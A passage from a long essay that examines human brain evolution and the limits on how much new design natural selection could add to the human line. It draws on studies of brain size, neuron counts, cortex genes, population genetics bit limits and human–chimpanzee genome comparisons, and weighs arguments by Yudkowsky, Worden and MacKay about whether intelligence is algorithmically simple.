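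Humans do stand out when compared with other mammals over similarly long periods, which is a fairer comparison. In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) analysed 1,504 species and found that brain mass, after allowing for body mass, evolved 23 times faster on the branch leading to humans than the background rate for mammals. Their model expresses the rate as the variance of possible changes, so a rate 23 times higher corresponds to about five times as much change as usual (roughly the square root of 23). The rate was also high for Temminck's mouse, a small African species, at about 21 times the background rate, and for elephants, at about 16 times.

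Researchers have disagreed about whether the human brain grew exceptionally fast. According to Miller and colleagues, the earlier paper *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* found an exceptional increase in the absolute size of the human brain, but no exceptional rate after accounting for body size. The paper also showed that brains had grown independently in all the major groups of primates.

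Miller's team tested the brain's final size, using data from 225 living primates to predict that a primate with our body mass and ancestry would have a brain of about 438 cubic centimetres. The human brain was 238 per cent larger than that. Australopith brains were already nearly 60 per cent larger than predicted. The team also concluded that growth had accelerated, but they had only nine species from the human line to test. A model with both acceleration and an upward trend fitted barely better than one with acceleration alone. Püschel's finding of faster growth in later species makes the acceleration more credible, but Robert Barton worked on both analyses and on the one of 1,504 mammals, so the three studies are not fully independent.

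The human brain grew, with interruptions, for two million years, and this duration may be the most unusual thing about the trend. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite a survey of 251 fossil sequences from many kinds of organism, in which steady change in one direction best described only 5 per cent. More sensitive methods raise this to 13 per cent. One possible reason for these low figures is that most such trends end within about 10,000 years, too soon for fossils to record them.

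So step 1 is true by comparison with most mammals. But step 1 is meant to show that evolution had too little time for much new design, and brain size is a poor guide to how much new design there was time for. Selection could have tripled the brain dozens of times in the time available, but building a complicated new mechanism might take much longer.

### More neurons in familiar proportions

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose team traced an important change in brain organisation to early primates, also produced the standard estimate of how many neurons people have. Earlier researchers had counted cells in thin slices of tissue and scaled up the counts, which is unreliable because cells are packed much more densely in some parts of the brain than in others. Her team instead dissolved the cells of whole brain regions while keeping their nuclei intact, then counted the nuclei in a few drops of the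 evenly mixed liquid and calculated the total.

In 2009, researchers reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men. About 16 billion were in the cerebral cortex, which is mostly neocortex and is heavily involved in perception, planning and language. Another 69 billion were in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The team estimated, by scaling up from other primates, that a chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons.

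The early primate change affected how many neurons a larger brain holds. In rodents, bigger brains have bigger, more widely spaced neurons, so a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to have the human number, 86 billion. In primates, neurons stay roughly the same size, and a brain with twice the mass has about twice as many. Humans follow this rule closely, so Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. If she is right, our brains gained far more neurons per gram of growth than a rodent's would have, because of a change that was already tens of millions of years old.

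Neuron counts alone don't explain intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. Humans have more neurons in the cortex than elephants and apes do, but the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has even more, an estimated 37 billion. Unless this whale is much more intelligent than we know, how neurons connect and what they do must also matter a great deal.

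The main parts of the brain also grew together. Miller and colleagues found that the human neocortex is very large for our body mass but no larger than expected given the rest of the brain. In their analysis, the neocortex's share of the brain increased only once in a broad group of primates, in the common ancestor of tarsiers, monkeys and apes. The cerebellum's share increased in the ancestors of all apes, including ours, long before there were humans.

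Researchers have argued for longer about the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that helps us plan and control impulses. An old view was that it had expanded disproportionately in humans. In 2013 Barton and Venditti argued that human frontal lobes are about as large as expected for a primate brain of our size, and in 2016 Herculano-Houzel's group reported that the prefrontal region contains about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in humans and other primates alike. Chad Donahue and colleagues disagreed in 2018. In their brain scans, the prefrontal share of the cortex's grey matter was about 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and up to 1.9 times as large as in macaques. The difference was greater for white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect neurons over long distances.

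Much of this disagreement arises because no groove or fold marks the edge of the prefrontal cortex in the same way in every species. The result also depends on whether humans are compared with apes or monkeys, since apes already differ from monkeys. But even on Donahue's figures, the prefrontal cortex grew mainly because the whole brain did. The factor of 1.2 is small compared with the more than threefold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees.

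### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Geneticists have identified some mutations that may have enlarged the human brain. Two of the best studied each arose when a cell accidentally copied part of an existing gene. Other living apes have no working version of either.

One of them is *ARHGAP11B*, which appeared about 5 million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. A later change to one letter of its DNA gave its protein a new ending. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported that adding the gene to mouse embryos produced more of the cells that divide to make neurons. Some of the embryos developed folds in their cortex, which is normally smooth in mice. When researchers put the gene into marmosets, small South American monkeys, the fetuses also developed a larger and more folded cortex. They ended these pregnancies before birth for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how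 the monkeys would have behaved. In a 2021 experiment, adult mice with the gene had a larger cortex and did better on a test of flexible memory.

The other is a small family of genes called *NOTCH2NL*, which became active 3 to 4 million years ago. These genes keep stem cells in the growing brain multiplying for longer before they turn into neurons. People missing the stretch of DNA that contains some of these genes often have unusually small heads, and people with an extra copy of it often have large ones. That stretch also contains other genes, so *NOTCH2NL* may not cause the whole effect.

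Changes of this kind can have a very short description. If each round of cell division doubles the number of stem cells, tripling the number takes fewer than two extra rounds. This is like changing the number of times a loop repeats in a computer program, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. A larger brain also needs a larger skull, more blood and more food, but growth alone can require little new design.

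These genes are usually dated to at least a million years before the brain growth that Gingerich sees starting about 2 million years ago. The dating is uncertain, and later mutations may have changed what the genes do. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that a lack of suitable mutations kept our ancestors' brains small. Perhaps larger brains were possible, but their drawbacks still outweighed their benefits.

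### Changes in timing and layout

One change besides size was the timing of brain growth. A newborn human's brain is less than a third of its adult size, compared with about 40 per cent in a chimpanzee. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* reports that, among the mammals measured, humans evolved fastest towards a smaller share of brain growth before birth. Some other mammals are born with even less developed brains, but this is normal for their groups, whereas most primates are born relatively mature. Because of this shift, much more of a human brain's growth happens while the child is watching and listening to other people. A small change in the timing of growth could therefore make a large difference to what a brain learns, even if its learning algorithm stayed the same.

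Fossils preserve some evidence of the brain's layout, because the brain leaves faint impressions on the inside of the skull. In 2021 Marcia Ponce de León and colleagues argued that the earliest *Homo* still had frontal lobes like an ape's, and that a more human arrangement appeared only between 1.7 and 1.5 million years ago. In 2018 Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that the brain's shape kept changing even after it reached its full size. The oldest *Homo sapiens* skulls, from 300,000 years ago, held brains about as large as ours but longer and lower, and the rounded shape of today's brains developed gradually over the next 200,000 years or so.

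Such impressions don't show the brain's internal wiring. The rounder shape may reflect a change in how humans thought, or the brain may just have changed shape to fit a skull with a smaller face. The fossils are evidence against the idea that the human brain is just a scaled-up australopith brain, but they don't show whether the learning algorithm changed.

### Brain size and test scores

The link between brain size and intelligence in living people is another test of what brain growth can do. To argue that intelligence is intelligible, Salamon and colleagues relied on research up to 2007, including a 2005 review that put the correlation between brain volume and intelligence test scores at about 0.33. Later estimates are lower. In 2022 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.24. The earlier figure may be too high because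 small studies with weak results are less likely to be published.

A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Some of this link may not be causal, because good nutrition in childhood could improve both brain growth and test performance. Comparing siblings removes some of these influences. In a 2019 study of about a thousand people, the correlation within families was 0.18, so family background doesn't explain the whole link. Men's brains are about 10 per cent larger than women's, a full standard deviation, yet men and women have nearly the same average scores, so other factors can easily offset any effect of brain size.

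A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to 3.6 IQ points for each standard deviation of brain size. Growth from 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres is about 11 standard deviations, so if this relationship held throughout, a rough estimate is that it would add 40 points. People who score 40 points below average can usually hold a conversation and learn new words every week. No ape has learned to do either at anything like a human level, and it seems unlikely that australopiths could.

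This calculation is only suggestive, because it extends a pattern among healthy adults to brains far outside their range, and no IQ scale covers both apes and people. Brain size may also make more difference between species than among humans. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that absolute brain volume predicts mental ability across primates better than measures that adjust for body size, but those primates also differ in many other ways. The human data alone suggest that adding tissue helps, but far too little to account for the difference between us and other apes.

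### Two small-brained species

*Homo naledi*, a species from South Africa, had a brain of around 500 cubic centimetres, yet it lived only about 300,000 years ago, when other human species had brains nearly three times as large. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, had an even smaller brain and survived until perhaps 60,000 years ago. Gingerich leaves both species out of his analysis and takes them as evidence that "other paths were possible" in human evolution.

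If these species were much cleverer than apes, then brain size matters less than the way a brain is organised. There is some evidence that they were. Impressions inside *naledi* skulls suggest that its frontal lobes were laid out more like those of other *Homo* species than those of apes. Archaeologists on Flores have found stone tools in the same layers as *floresiensis* fossils. The discoverers of *naledi* have claimed that it buried its dead, but many archaeologists find the evidence unconvincing. Neither species left signs of technology nearly as varied as that of later humans with large brains.

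*Homo floresiensis* may also show that evolution can reverse the trend toward larger brains. Some researchers think that it descended from *Homo erectus* and shrank on its island, as elephants and hippos have done on others, which would mean its brain lost about half its volume. Others think its ancestors were always small. If the brain did shrink, the drawbacks of extra brain tissue must sometimes have outweighed the benefits, even in our own genus.

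### Did better algorithms make larger brains worthwhile?

Yudkowsky (2013) bases an argument on this trade-off in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report about how quickly a machine might improve itself. Salamon and colleagues see the gains from extra brain tissue as a sign that evolution could get more intelligence out of the same plan. Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite conclusion from brain growth. He thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic", for two reasons.

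One argument is that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an australopith's brain had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. The guppies and the field studies confirm that size can change fast. But the conclusion follows only if larger brains were a great advantage all along. If their benefits usually did no more than offset their drawbacks, growth would have been slow, or would have stopped for long periods, even if a larger brain needed no better algorithm. Gingerich's two level periods together lasted about two million years, and better algorithms are only one of the things that could have been missing then.

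His other reason is about energy. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscles, the immune system or offspring. Over time, selection should balance these uses until a little more energy would do about equal good in any of them. If a mutation then lets the brain do the same thinking with less tissue, and further thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should shrink and free energy for other uses. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms had made each extra bit of brain tissue more valuable.

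Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power made engines worth using for more purposes.

The energy argument is stronger than the one about speed. The brain could settle at a much larger size only if extra tissue became more useful or easier to sustain. But Yudkowsky doesn't show that algorithms were responsible. More meat, or later cooked food, could have provided the energy for a larger brain. Tools or language could have given each person more worth learning, a possibility that belongs with cultural explanations of the human difference.

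A mathematical model illustrates how causes outside the brain could produce the same growth. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), simulated females divide their energy between brain, reproductive and other tissues as they grow. They obtain this energy, sometimes alone and sometimes with or against others, by using skills that the brain has to learn and maintain. Estimates of the energy each tissue uses come from data on real people. González-Forero reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species, from australopiths to modern humans, by changing only the mix of challenges, how partners' skills combine, and how quickly the benefits of further learning decline. Simulated brains reached human size when individuals mostly faced difficult environmental problems alone and could still gain a lot from learning more.

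In this model, selection favours females with more ovarian follicles, which determine how many offspring they can have. Brains get larger because development links their size to the number of follicles, not because selection acts on brain size directly. If the model is right, it may be a mistake to ask what larger brains were selected for, since they could have been a by-product of selection on another trait.

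The model is very different from real populations. It has no males, and offspring are clones of their mothers apart from mutations. Changing a single setting can also make brain size collapse. More importantly for Yudkowsky's argument, one of the changes that produces large brains has more than one possible explanation. González-Forero suggests that the benefits of learning declined more slowly because skilled people could keep learning from knowledge that others had accumulated, though he doesn't model culture itself. A better learning algorithm might have had the same effect. His results therefore show what kind of change would have made large brains worthwhile, but not whether it happened in the genes or in the surrounding culture.

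Yudkowsky also draws a more modest conclusion that holds up well, which is that not every step up in intelligence takes an enormous increase in computing power, contrary to what some people claim. Brain volume roughly tripled from australopiths to modern humans, along with whatever improvements in algorithms and culture came with it. If such steps always required brains a hundred times larger, humans could not exist.

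Salamon's reading and Yudkowsky's could both be partly right. Growth needed few instructions, as the cortex genes suggest, and it probably became advantageous because something else had changed. Neither reading shows how complicated that other change was. Even if it was an improvement in the learning algorithm, it could have been as slight as a longer period in which young brains stay easy to modify, or as extensive as a set of new circuits for grammar. The energy argument holds either way, because it depends only on how much the change raised the value of brain tissue, however many genes were involved.

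## How much new design can natural selection add in the time available?

Step 2 of the argument is that natural selection can add only a little new design in a few million years. Population geneticists have studied the speed of selection for about a century, and some have expressed its limit in bits, which also measure the length of a computer program. For the human line, their methods give estimates from a few kilobytes to many megabytes. Most of the disagreement is about whether useful mutations have to spread one at a time.

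### How one gene variant spreads

A new mutation starts in a single individual, and chance eliminates most mutations, even helpful ones, within a few generations. The carrier may die in a flood or pass on only the other copy of the gene. Geneticists measure a variant's advantage by its selection coefficient, s. If s is 0.03, carriers leave 3 per cent more offspring than everyone else. In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed that such a variant has a chance of only about 2s of reaching fixation, meaning that every member of the population carries it.

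A variant that escapes early loss multiplies by about 1 + s in each generation. In a population of N, it takes roughly ln(N)/s generations to become common and about as long again to replace the last copies of the old version, so the total is about 2 ln(N)/s. Yudkowsky has used the example of a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000:

2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03 = 2 × 13.12 / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations

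A mutation with a 3 per cent fitness advantage, which is large, would take about 22,000 years to spread through a human population. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, it would take more than 600,000 years.

The wait for the right mutation can be longer still. A given letter of human DNA changes to a particular other letter about once in 250 million copies. For most of their history, humans had an effective population size of only about 10,000, meaning that chance affected their genes as much as it would in an idealised population of 10,000 breeding adults. A particular one-letter mutation would arise in such a population about once in 12,500 generations. If it had a 6 per cent chance of spreading each time it arose, the average wait for one that spread would be around 200,000 generations, most of the 260,000 since the split from chimpanzees. Real waits are often much shorter, because many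 different mutations can have similar effects and because a variant may already be present when conditions begin to favour it.

### Changes that depend on each other

Yudkowsky points out that a mutation which helps only in combination with another can spread only after the other has become common. Suppose A is useful by itself, B is useful only to animals that have A, and C is useful only to animals that have both. These mutations must spread roughly in order. If each takes 875 generations, about 300 can spread in 260,000 generations. The number could be a little higher, since B becomes useful before every animal has A, or far lower if the right mutations are slow to arise.

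Independent changes can spread at the same time. Sexual reproduction makes this much easier, because a child can inherit one useful variant from its mother and another from its father. In a species that reproduces by cloning, the descendants of two mutants with different useful variants compete, and one of the variants usually disappears.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that fewer than −(Nₑ/2) ln(1 − L) helpful mutations can spread at once, where Nₑ is the effective population size and L is roughly the share of reproduction that a species can spare for this kind of selection (*Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, 1995). He thought 0.1 a reasonable value of L for large mammals. With an effective population of 10,000, the limit is then about 500 mutations.

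If every mutation changes the effect of every other, evolution can stop almost immediately. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes this case using a standard mathematical model of interacting genes. A population starts with a random genome of 5 million letters and keeps each helpful mutation. Selection eventually corrects about three-quarters of the letters if they don't interact, but if they all interact, the population makes only about 17 improvements. More time wouldn't help it after that, because any single-letter change would make the genome worse. Real genomes lie somewhere between these two cases, so a limit based only on the number of generations may be far too high for some kinds of design.

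### Haldane's cost of selection

Haldane proposed the first limit on the speed of selection in 1957. While a better variant spreads, part of the population still carries the inferior one and reproduces less than it could. He added up this shortfall over the entire time the variant takes to spread. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a post on the blog Fruit of Preterition, gives a short version of the calculation.

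When the better variant has frequency p, the shortfall in one generation is about s(1 − p). Because p rises by about s p(1 − p) per generation, a small rise dp takes dp / [s p(1 − p)] generations. Multiplying the shortfall per generation by this number of generations cancels s and leaves dp/p. Summing this from the starting frequency p₀ to 1 gives a total shortfall of −ln p₀.

If a variant starts as one copy in 20,000 and spreads through the population, the shortfall in offspring, added up over all generations, is about 9.9 times the size of the population. This total doesn't depend on the size of the variant's advantage, because a stronger advantage makes the variant spread faster but raises the shortfall per generation by the same factor.

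Haldane put the typical cost of a substitution at 30, partly because a helpful variant may do little for those who inherit only one copy. If a species could spare about a tenth of its reproduction for this, it could complete one substitution every 300 generations. The human line would then have had time for fewer than 900, including all changes to traits unrelated to intelligence, such as the immune system and the feet. According to a review essay in Inference, Haldane thought this cost was perhaps the main factor that sets the speed of evolution.

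His figure is too strict if animals compete for a limited number of places, because an animal that dies young may carry twenty inferior variants, and its one death then counts towards twenty substitutions. In 1968 Kimura estimated that mammals replace a letter of DNA every couple of years, far faster than Haldane's limit allowed. He concluded that most of these replacements have no effect on survival and spread by chance. Geneticists have since confirmed that selection played no part in most of the genetic differences between related species.

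### Counting bits

In 1961 Kimura used Haldane's cost of selection to measure the information that selection puts into a genome. If one animal in 16 carries a variant, picking a carrier at random is as unlikely as guessing four coin tosses correctly. Once every animal carries the variant, selection has added four bits. Kimura's limit is one bit per generation for a population that can double each generation, where half the offspring must die to keep numbers steady. Yudkowsky gave a version of this argument in a 2007 blog post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has picked one child in eight and supplied at most three bits.

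The physicist Robert Worden extended the limit to sexual species in 1995 and defended it in a later note. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) measures information in the bodies and behaviour of a species rather than in its DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes all of them blue, the species gains one bit. It also gains one bit if selection halves the spread of body weights. When each couple has n offspring on average, the limit is log₂(n/2) bits per generation, shared among all evolving traits. Four offspring allow one bit and eight allow two. A fish that lays a million eggs could gain nearly 19 bits, so the limit is much lower for apes than for many other animals.

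Worden expects actual rates to be far lower. He considers a trait that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 per cent, such as a new sense organ in a fish. The right combination of features would almost never arise at once, so he divides the trait into ten stages of four bits, each worth 2 per cent. About one animal in 16 has the features for the next stage by chance, and these take about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, which gives a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

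Worden then applies the limit to brains. Animals have had complex brains for some 500 million years, or about 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, the total would be 10 million bits, about as much information as the text of a long novel. Worden treats this as a rough ceiling for the design of any animal's brain. The human brain has been growing quickly for only about 2 million years, so he concludes that at most a few per cent of its design is new. In a related paper, *The evolution of language by sexual selection*, he puts the design added since language began at no more than a few kilobytes. He infers that the human brain has "more neural circuits, rather than different neural circuits".

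Worden's ceiling of 10 million bits would support the case for simplicity more strongly than the speed of human evolution can. Step 4 requires both the inherited design and the human addition to be simple, and the ceiling would cover both. But the ceiling comes from applying a limit of about one bit per generation to half a billion years of animal evolution, and it is only as reliable as that limit.

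### What sexual reproduction changes

The physicist David MacKay got a very different answer in a 1999 paper, which later became a chapter of his textbook on information theory. In his model, a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half survives to breed. If the animals reproduce by cloning, the population gains about one bit per generation, as Kimura had said. If they reproduce sexually, it gains on the order of √G bits. For a genome of 100 million sites, that is around 10,000 bits per generation.

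The square root arises because, if each site is good or bad at random, animals typically differ from the average by around √G good sites. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by a similar amount. In a population that reproduces by cloning, this works only briefly, because the survivors are soon all descended from a few of the best animals and hardly differ from one another. Sexual reproduction shuffles the survivors' genes and restores the differences, so the next round of selection can raise the average about as much as the last.

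Worden calls it absurd to assume that fitness is simply a sum of many factors. Proteins fold into working shapes only if many of their parts fit together, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme is missing. He says fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any one factor is zero.

But multiplication by itself doesn't undermine MacKay's result, because survival in his model depends only on an animal's rank, and adding the logarithms of positive factors ranks animals in the same order as multiplying the factors. Worden's objection is much stronger for variants that are useful only in particular combinations, as many must be in a newly evolving protein or neural circuit.

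He also argues that MacKay's rate would let a new 40-bit trait evolve within a single generation. He misreads the model, which spreads the 10,000 bits over 100 million sites. In one generation, the average animal gains one good site per 10,000 sites, so an average set of 40 sites gains 0.004 of a good site. Completing any particular trait still takes thousands of generations. Sexual reproduction allows a huge number of improvements to spread together, but it doesn't make each one spread faster.

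Yudkowsky ran into the same problem when he tried to calculate how much information selection could protect from new mutations. According to a LessWrong summary, he estimated an upper limit of 25 megabytes for the human genome. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, then simulated a sexual population and found that the amount of information selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added to his post that the entire human genome could be meaningful if this result held generally. According to the same summary, Worden's result must be wrong or rest on additional assumptions.

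### A more general limit

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) explain where these assumptions enter. They measure information by how much a population differs from what it would have been without selection. If selection fixes particular letters at n sites in a genome, and would fix the same letters again if evolution were rerun, the genome contains 2n bits of this information. The letters at the other sites are due to chance and would differ in a rerun.

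Information in a sexual population of size N provably grows by at most 2NC bits per generation, where C measures how unequally animals reproduce because of their genes. Earlier limits allowed roughly C bits per generation, so this newer limit is looser by a factor of about N.

The difference comes from genetic drift, the random change in how common a variant is. Without selection, a mutation that arises in one member of a cloning population of 100 has a 1 per cent chance of reaching fixation. To make fixation certain within one generation, only the carrier can breed. That adds log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, and C is also 6.6, so each unit of C yields one bit. If selection is weak, drift moves the variant's frequency up and down, and selection only has to shift the odds slightly. Each unit of C can then yield up to 100 bits. Kimura and Worden left drift out of their calculations, so they got the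 much stricter limit that applies when selection is strong.

Weak selection adds very little information at any one site, but it can act on many sites at once. In a simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 1,000 sites held 0.088 bits each, for a total of 88 bits. Most human traits that geneticists have studied, including height and brain size, depend on thousands of variants with small effects, so this kind of selection is probably common.

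The three authors calculate that a species with an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 could in theory gain 600 million bits in a million generations, a tenth of what the human genome could hold. But they think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection is strong and therefore wasteful, and because changing conditions often reverse earlier gains.

### The budget for the human line

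At one bit per generation, 260,000 generations add 260,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes. The table compares this with the other rates.

| Rate assumed | Bits per generation | Total over 260,000 generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worden's illustration for the brain alone | 0.1 | 3 kilobytes |
| One bit for the whole body | 1 | 32 kilobytes |
| Bound of Hledík and colleagues, with C = 0.03 | 600 | 20 megabytes |
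| MacKay's model, with 100 million sites | about 10,000 at first | the whole model genome, 12.5 megabytes |

In MacKay's model, the population has more time than it can use, because it would correct nearly every site within a few tens of thousands of generations and then have nothing left to improve.

The smallest of these totals, 32 kilobytes, is the size of the program for the 1985 video game *Super Mario Bros.*, not counting its graphics. A programmer could fit many learning algorithms into that space, so even the strict limit would not prove that the human brain runs the same algorithm as an ape's.

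For a mechanism whose parts are useful only together, the estimate of a few hundred sequential steps is more relevant than the larger totals, which don't show how quickly selection can assemble such a mechanism. Several of these mechanisms could evolve at the same time, however. A small change to the strength of thousands of existing connections faces no comparable limit, so the information budget restricts new mechanisms much more than adjustments to existing ones.

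All these limits concern genes. *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, an essay that criticizes both Worden and MacKay, objects that Worden ignores cultural inheritance, but culture adds to what people learn rather than to their inborn design.

### What the genomes show

An international consortium published the first draft of the chimpanzee genome in 2005, so we can also compare it with ours directly. Scientific American's *Relative Distance* reported that human and chimpanzee DNA differed by 1.2 per cent in single letters, and that duplications and rearrangements of longer stretches added another 2.7 per cent. In a genome of 3 billion letters, 1.2 per cent is about 35 million differences. Roughly half of them, perhaps 18 million, arose in the human lineage.

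The 2005 draft had many gaps. In 2025 DongAhn Yoo and colleagues published complete genomes of six ape species and found that at least an eighth of an ape's genome could not be lined up one-to-one with another species' genome. Much of this DNA consists of repeated sequences near the ends and middles of chromosomes. These repeats add many letters to the difference between genomes but much less algorithmic complexity, because a short instruction such as "copy this stretch forty more times" can describe a long run of them.

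These figures limit how much the human lineage could have added, without relying on any theory of selection. An efficient list of 18 million one-letter changes would take about 23 megabytes, and insertions and rearrangements would add to that.

The useful part of the list is probably far shorter. In 2008 Adam Boyko and colleagues estimated that selection was responsible for 10 to 20 per cent of the differences between human and chimpanzee proteins, and chance for the rest. Other methods have given lower figures. A typical protein has changed by about one building block on the human line, and humans have around 20,000 genes for proteins. Boyko's estimate therefore implies some 2,000 to 4,000 helpful changes. Specifying a change's position in the genome and its new letter takes about 33 bits, so 4,000 changes come to about 16 kilobytes.

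That leaves out DNA that controls when and where genes are active. Geneticists have found around 3,000 short stretches that hardly changed during most of vertebrate evolution but changed quickly in humans. The best-known, *HAR1*, is 118 letters long. Chimpanzees and chickens differ at only two of them, but humans and chimpanzees differ at 18. Selection may not explain every case, because biased DNA repair can also produce bursts of change. If each of the 3,000 stretches had ten useful changes, the list would grow by about 120 kilobytes.

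Counting letters in this way can still give too high or too low a figure. Peck and Waxman warn against treating every site that selection protects as two bits of design. In their model with full interaction, the population ends up with a genome in which any change is harmful, so a simple count gives 10 million bits, even though nearly all the letters are still the random ones the population started with. Hledík and colleagues note that a count could also be too low, because many sites under very weak selection could together contain a good deal of information that no test of individual sites would detect.

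Studies of brain genes disagree on how unusual human evolution was. A news release from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute reported that genes controlling the brain's size and complexity had evolved much faster in humans than in other primates and mammals. Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace* reported that genes active in the brain had changed most slowly in humans and fastest in mice. The two findings concern different sets of genes, and a few genes could have changed quickly while most hardly changed. Chung-I Wu, a geneticist who worked on the later study, suggested that human brain proteins change slowly because each has to work with so many others. He thought that changes in gene activity, rather than in the proteins, set humans apart from chimpanzees.

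Step 2 therefore seems right in relative terms, because the genetic changes that mattered on the human line were probably few compared with everything that line had inherited. But the 32-kilobyte figure is not a hard limit. The main evidence that the addition was small is now the similarity of the genomes, and the limits on the speed of evolution add little.

### Why a few bits can have large effects

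A short genetic change can have a large effect because it acts on machinery that is already there. *Small DNA changes separate chimp and human brains* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) describes an experiment with *HARE5*, one of the fast-changing control regions. The human and chimpanzee versions differ by 16 DNA letters. Debra Silver and her colleagues at Duke University gave mouse embryos one version or the other, and those with the human version grew brains about 12 per cent larger. When the results appeared, her laboratory had not yet tested whether the adult mice behaved differently.

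Worden describes a more extreme possibility, in which moles lost their eyes because one gene switched off eye development while the rest of the instructions survived in their DNA. If their descendants returned to the surface, a single mutation might restore a complex organ within a few generations. He treats this as a temporary exception to his limit, since the instructions for the eye had already evolved over millions of years.

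Walter Gehring's group showed something similar in the laboratory in 1995. They switched on one gene in parts of a fruit fly embryo where it is normally inactive, and eyes grew on the adult fly's wings and legs. The change can be described briefly because it relies on thousands of other genes that contain the details of the eye.

Counting bits can also overstate how complicated a change is. Selection might enlarge the brain through variants at hundreds of sites, adding information at each one, while a program might need only one changed number to produce the same growth. The information that selection added to the human line therefore does not directly measure how much longer a program for a human mind must be than one for an ape's.

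## Does evolution find simple designs sooner than complex ones?

Simple forms have an advantage when mutations are random, but how long evolution takes to find a design depends much more on whether small steps towards it bring any benefit. This weakens one way of arguing from speed to simplicity without counting mutations. On that argument, natural selection searches without foresight, so it should find simple designs before complicated ones, and since it found human intelligence quickly, human intelligence is probably simple.

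### The inference in Bayesian form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With two rival hypotheses, it is:

new odds = old odds × P(fast | simple) / P(fast | complex)

P(fast | simple) is the probability that, if general intelligence is simple, the change from ape to human would be as fast as it was. P(fast | complex) is the corresponding probability if general intelligence is complex. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the speed favours simplicity over complexity.

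Suppose someone gives simplicity a 25 per cent chance before looking at the dates, or odds of 1 to 3. She guesses that evolution would make the change this quickly half the time if intelligence is simple, but only one time in ten if it is complex. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so her odds become 5 to 3, a probability of 62.5 per cent. If she thinks instead that evolution would be this quick half the time in either case, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 25 per cent. The size of the update depends only on this ratio, however unlikely the speed is. Chances of 0.5 per cent and 0.1 per cent would also give a ratio of 5, and two equal chances of one in a million would give a ratio of 1.

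The ratio also depends on what is claimed to be simple. It may be well above 1 for what evolution added in humans and still be close to 1 for general intelligence as a whole, which includes everything that apes already had.

### Why random mutation tends to produce simple forms

The best case for a ratio above 1 comes from research on how genes produce bodies. Genes work more like a program for growing an animal than like a drawing of one, and random changes to a program don't make every output equally likely. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey typing at random will almost never produce a thousand alternating zeros and ones. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the monkey only has to type a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500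 times. Regular outputs have short programs, so randomly typed programs produce them far more often than irregular ones.

The team uses a formula for the greatest possible chance that random genes will produce a form p:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(p) − b)

K̃(p) is an estimate of the form's algorithmic complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the system. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the upper limit on a form's probability by the same factor. Some simple forms may still be rare, because their probability can be far below the limit, but the forms that turn up in random samples usually have probabilities close to it.

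Johnston and colleagues first tested the idea on protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that stick together. They measured a complex's complexity by counting the different kinds of contact surface it needs to assemble itself. A ring of six identical proteins needs only one matching pair of surfaces, while an irregular cluster of six may need many. Among 34,287 known protein complexes, simple and symmetric arrangements were far more common than expected from the number of possible arrangements.

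"Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution" tested whether mutation alone could make symmetric shapes common, by simulating the evolution of square tiles that join along matching edges. Selection favoured all shapes made of 16 tiles equally, so it can't explain why some of them evolved more often than others. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 such shapes have the highest degrees of symmetry, but those 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over simulated populations, more than 200,000 times their share of the possible shapes.

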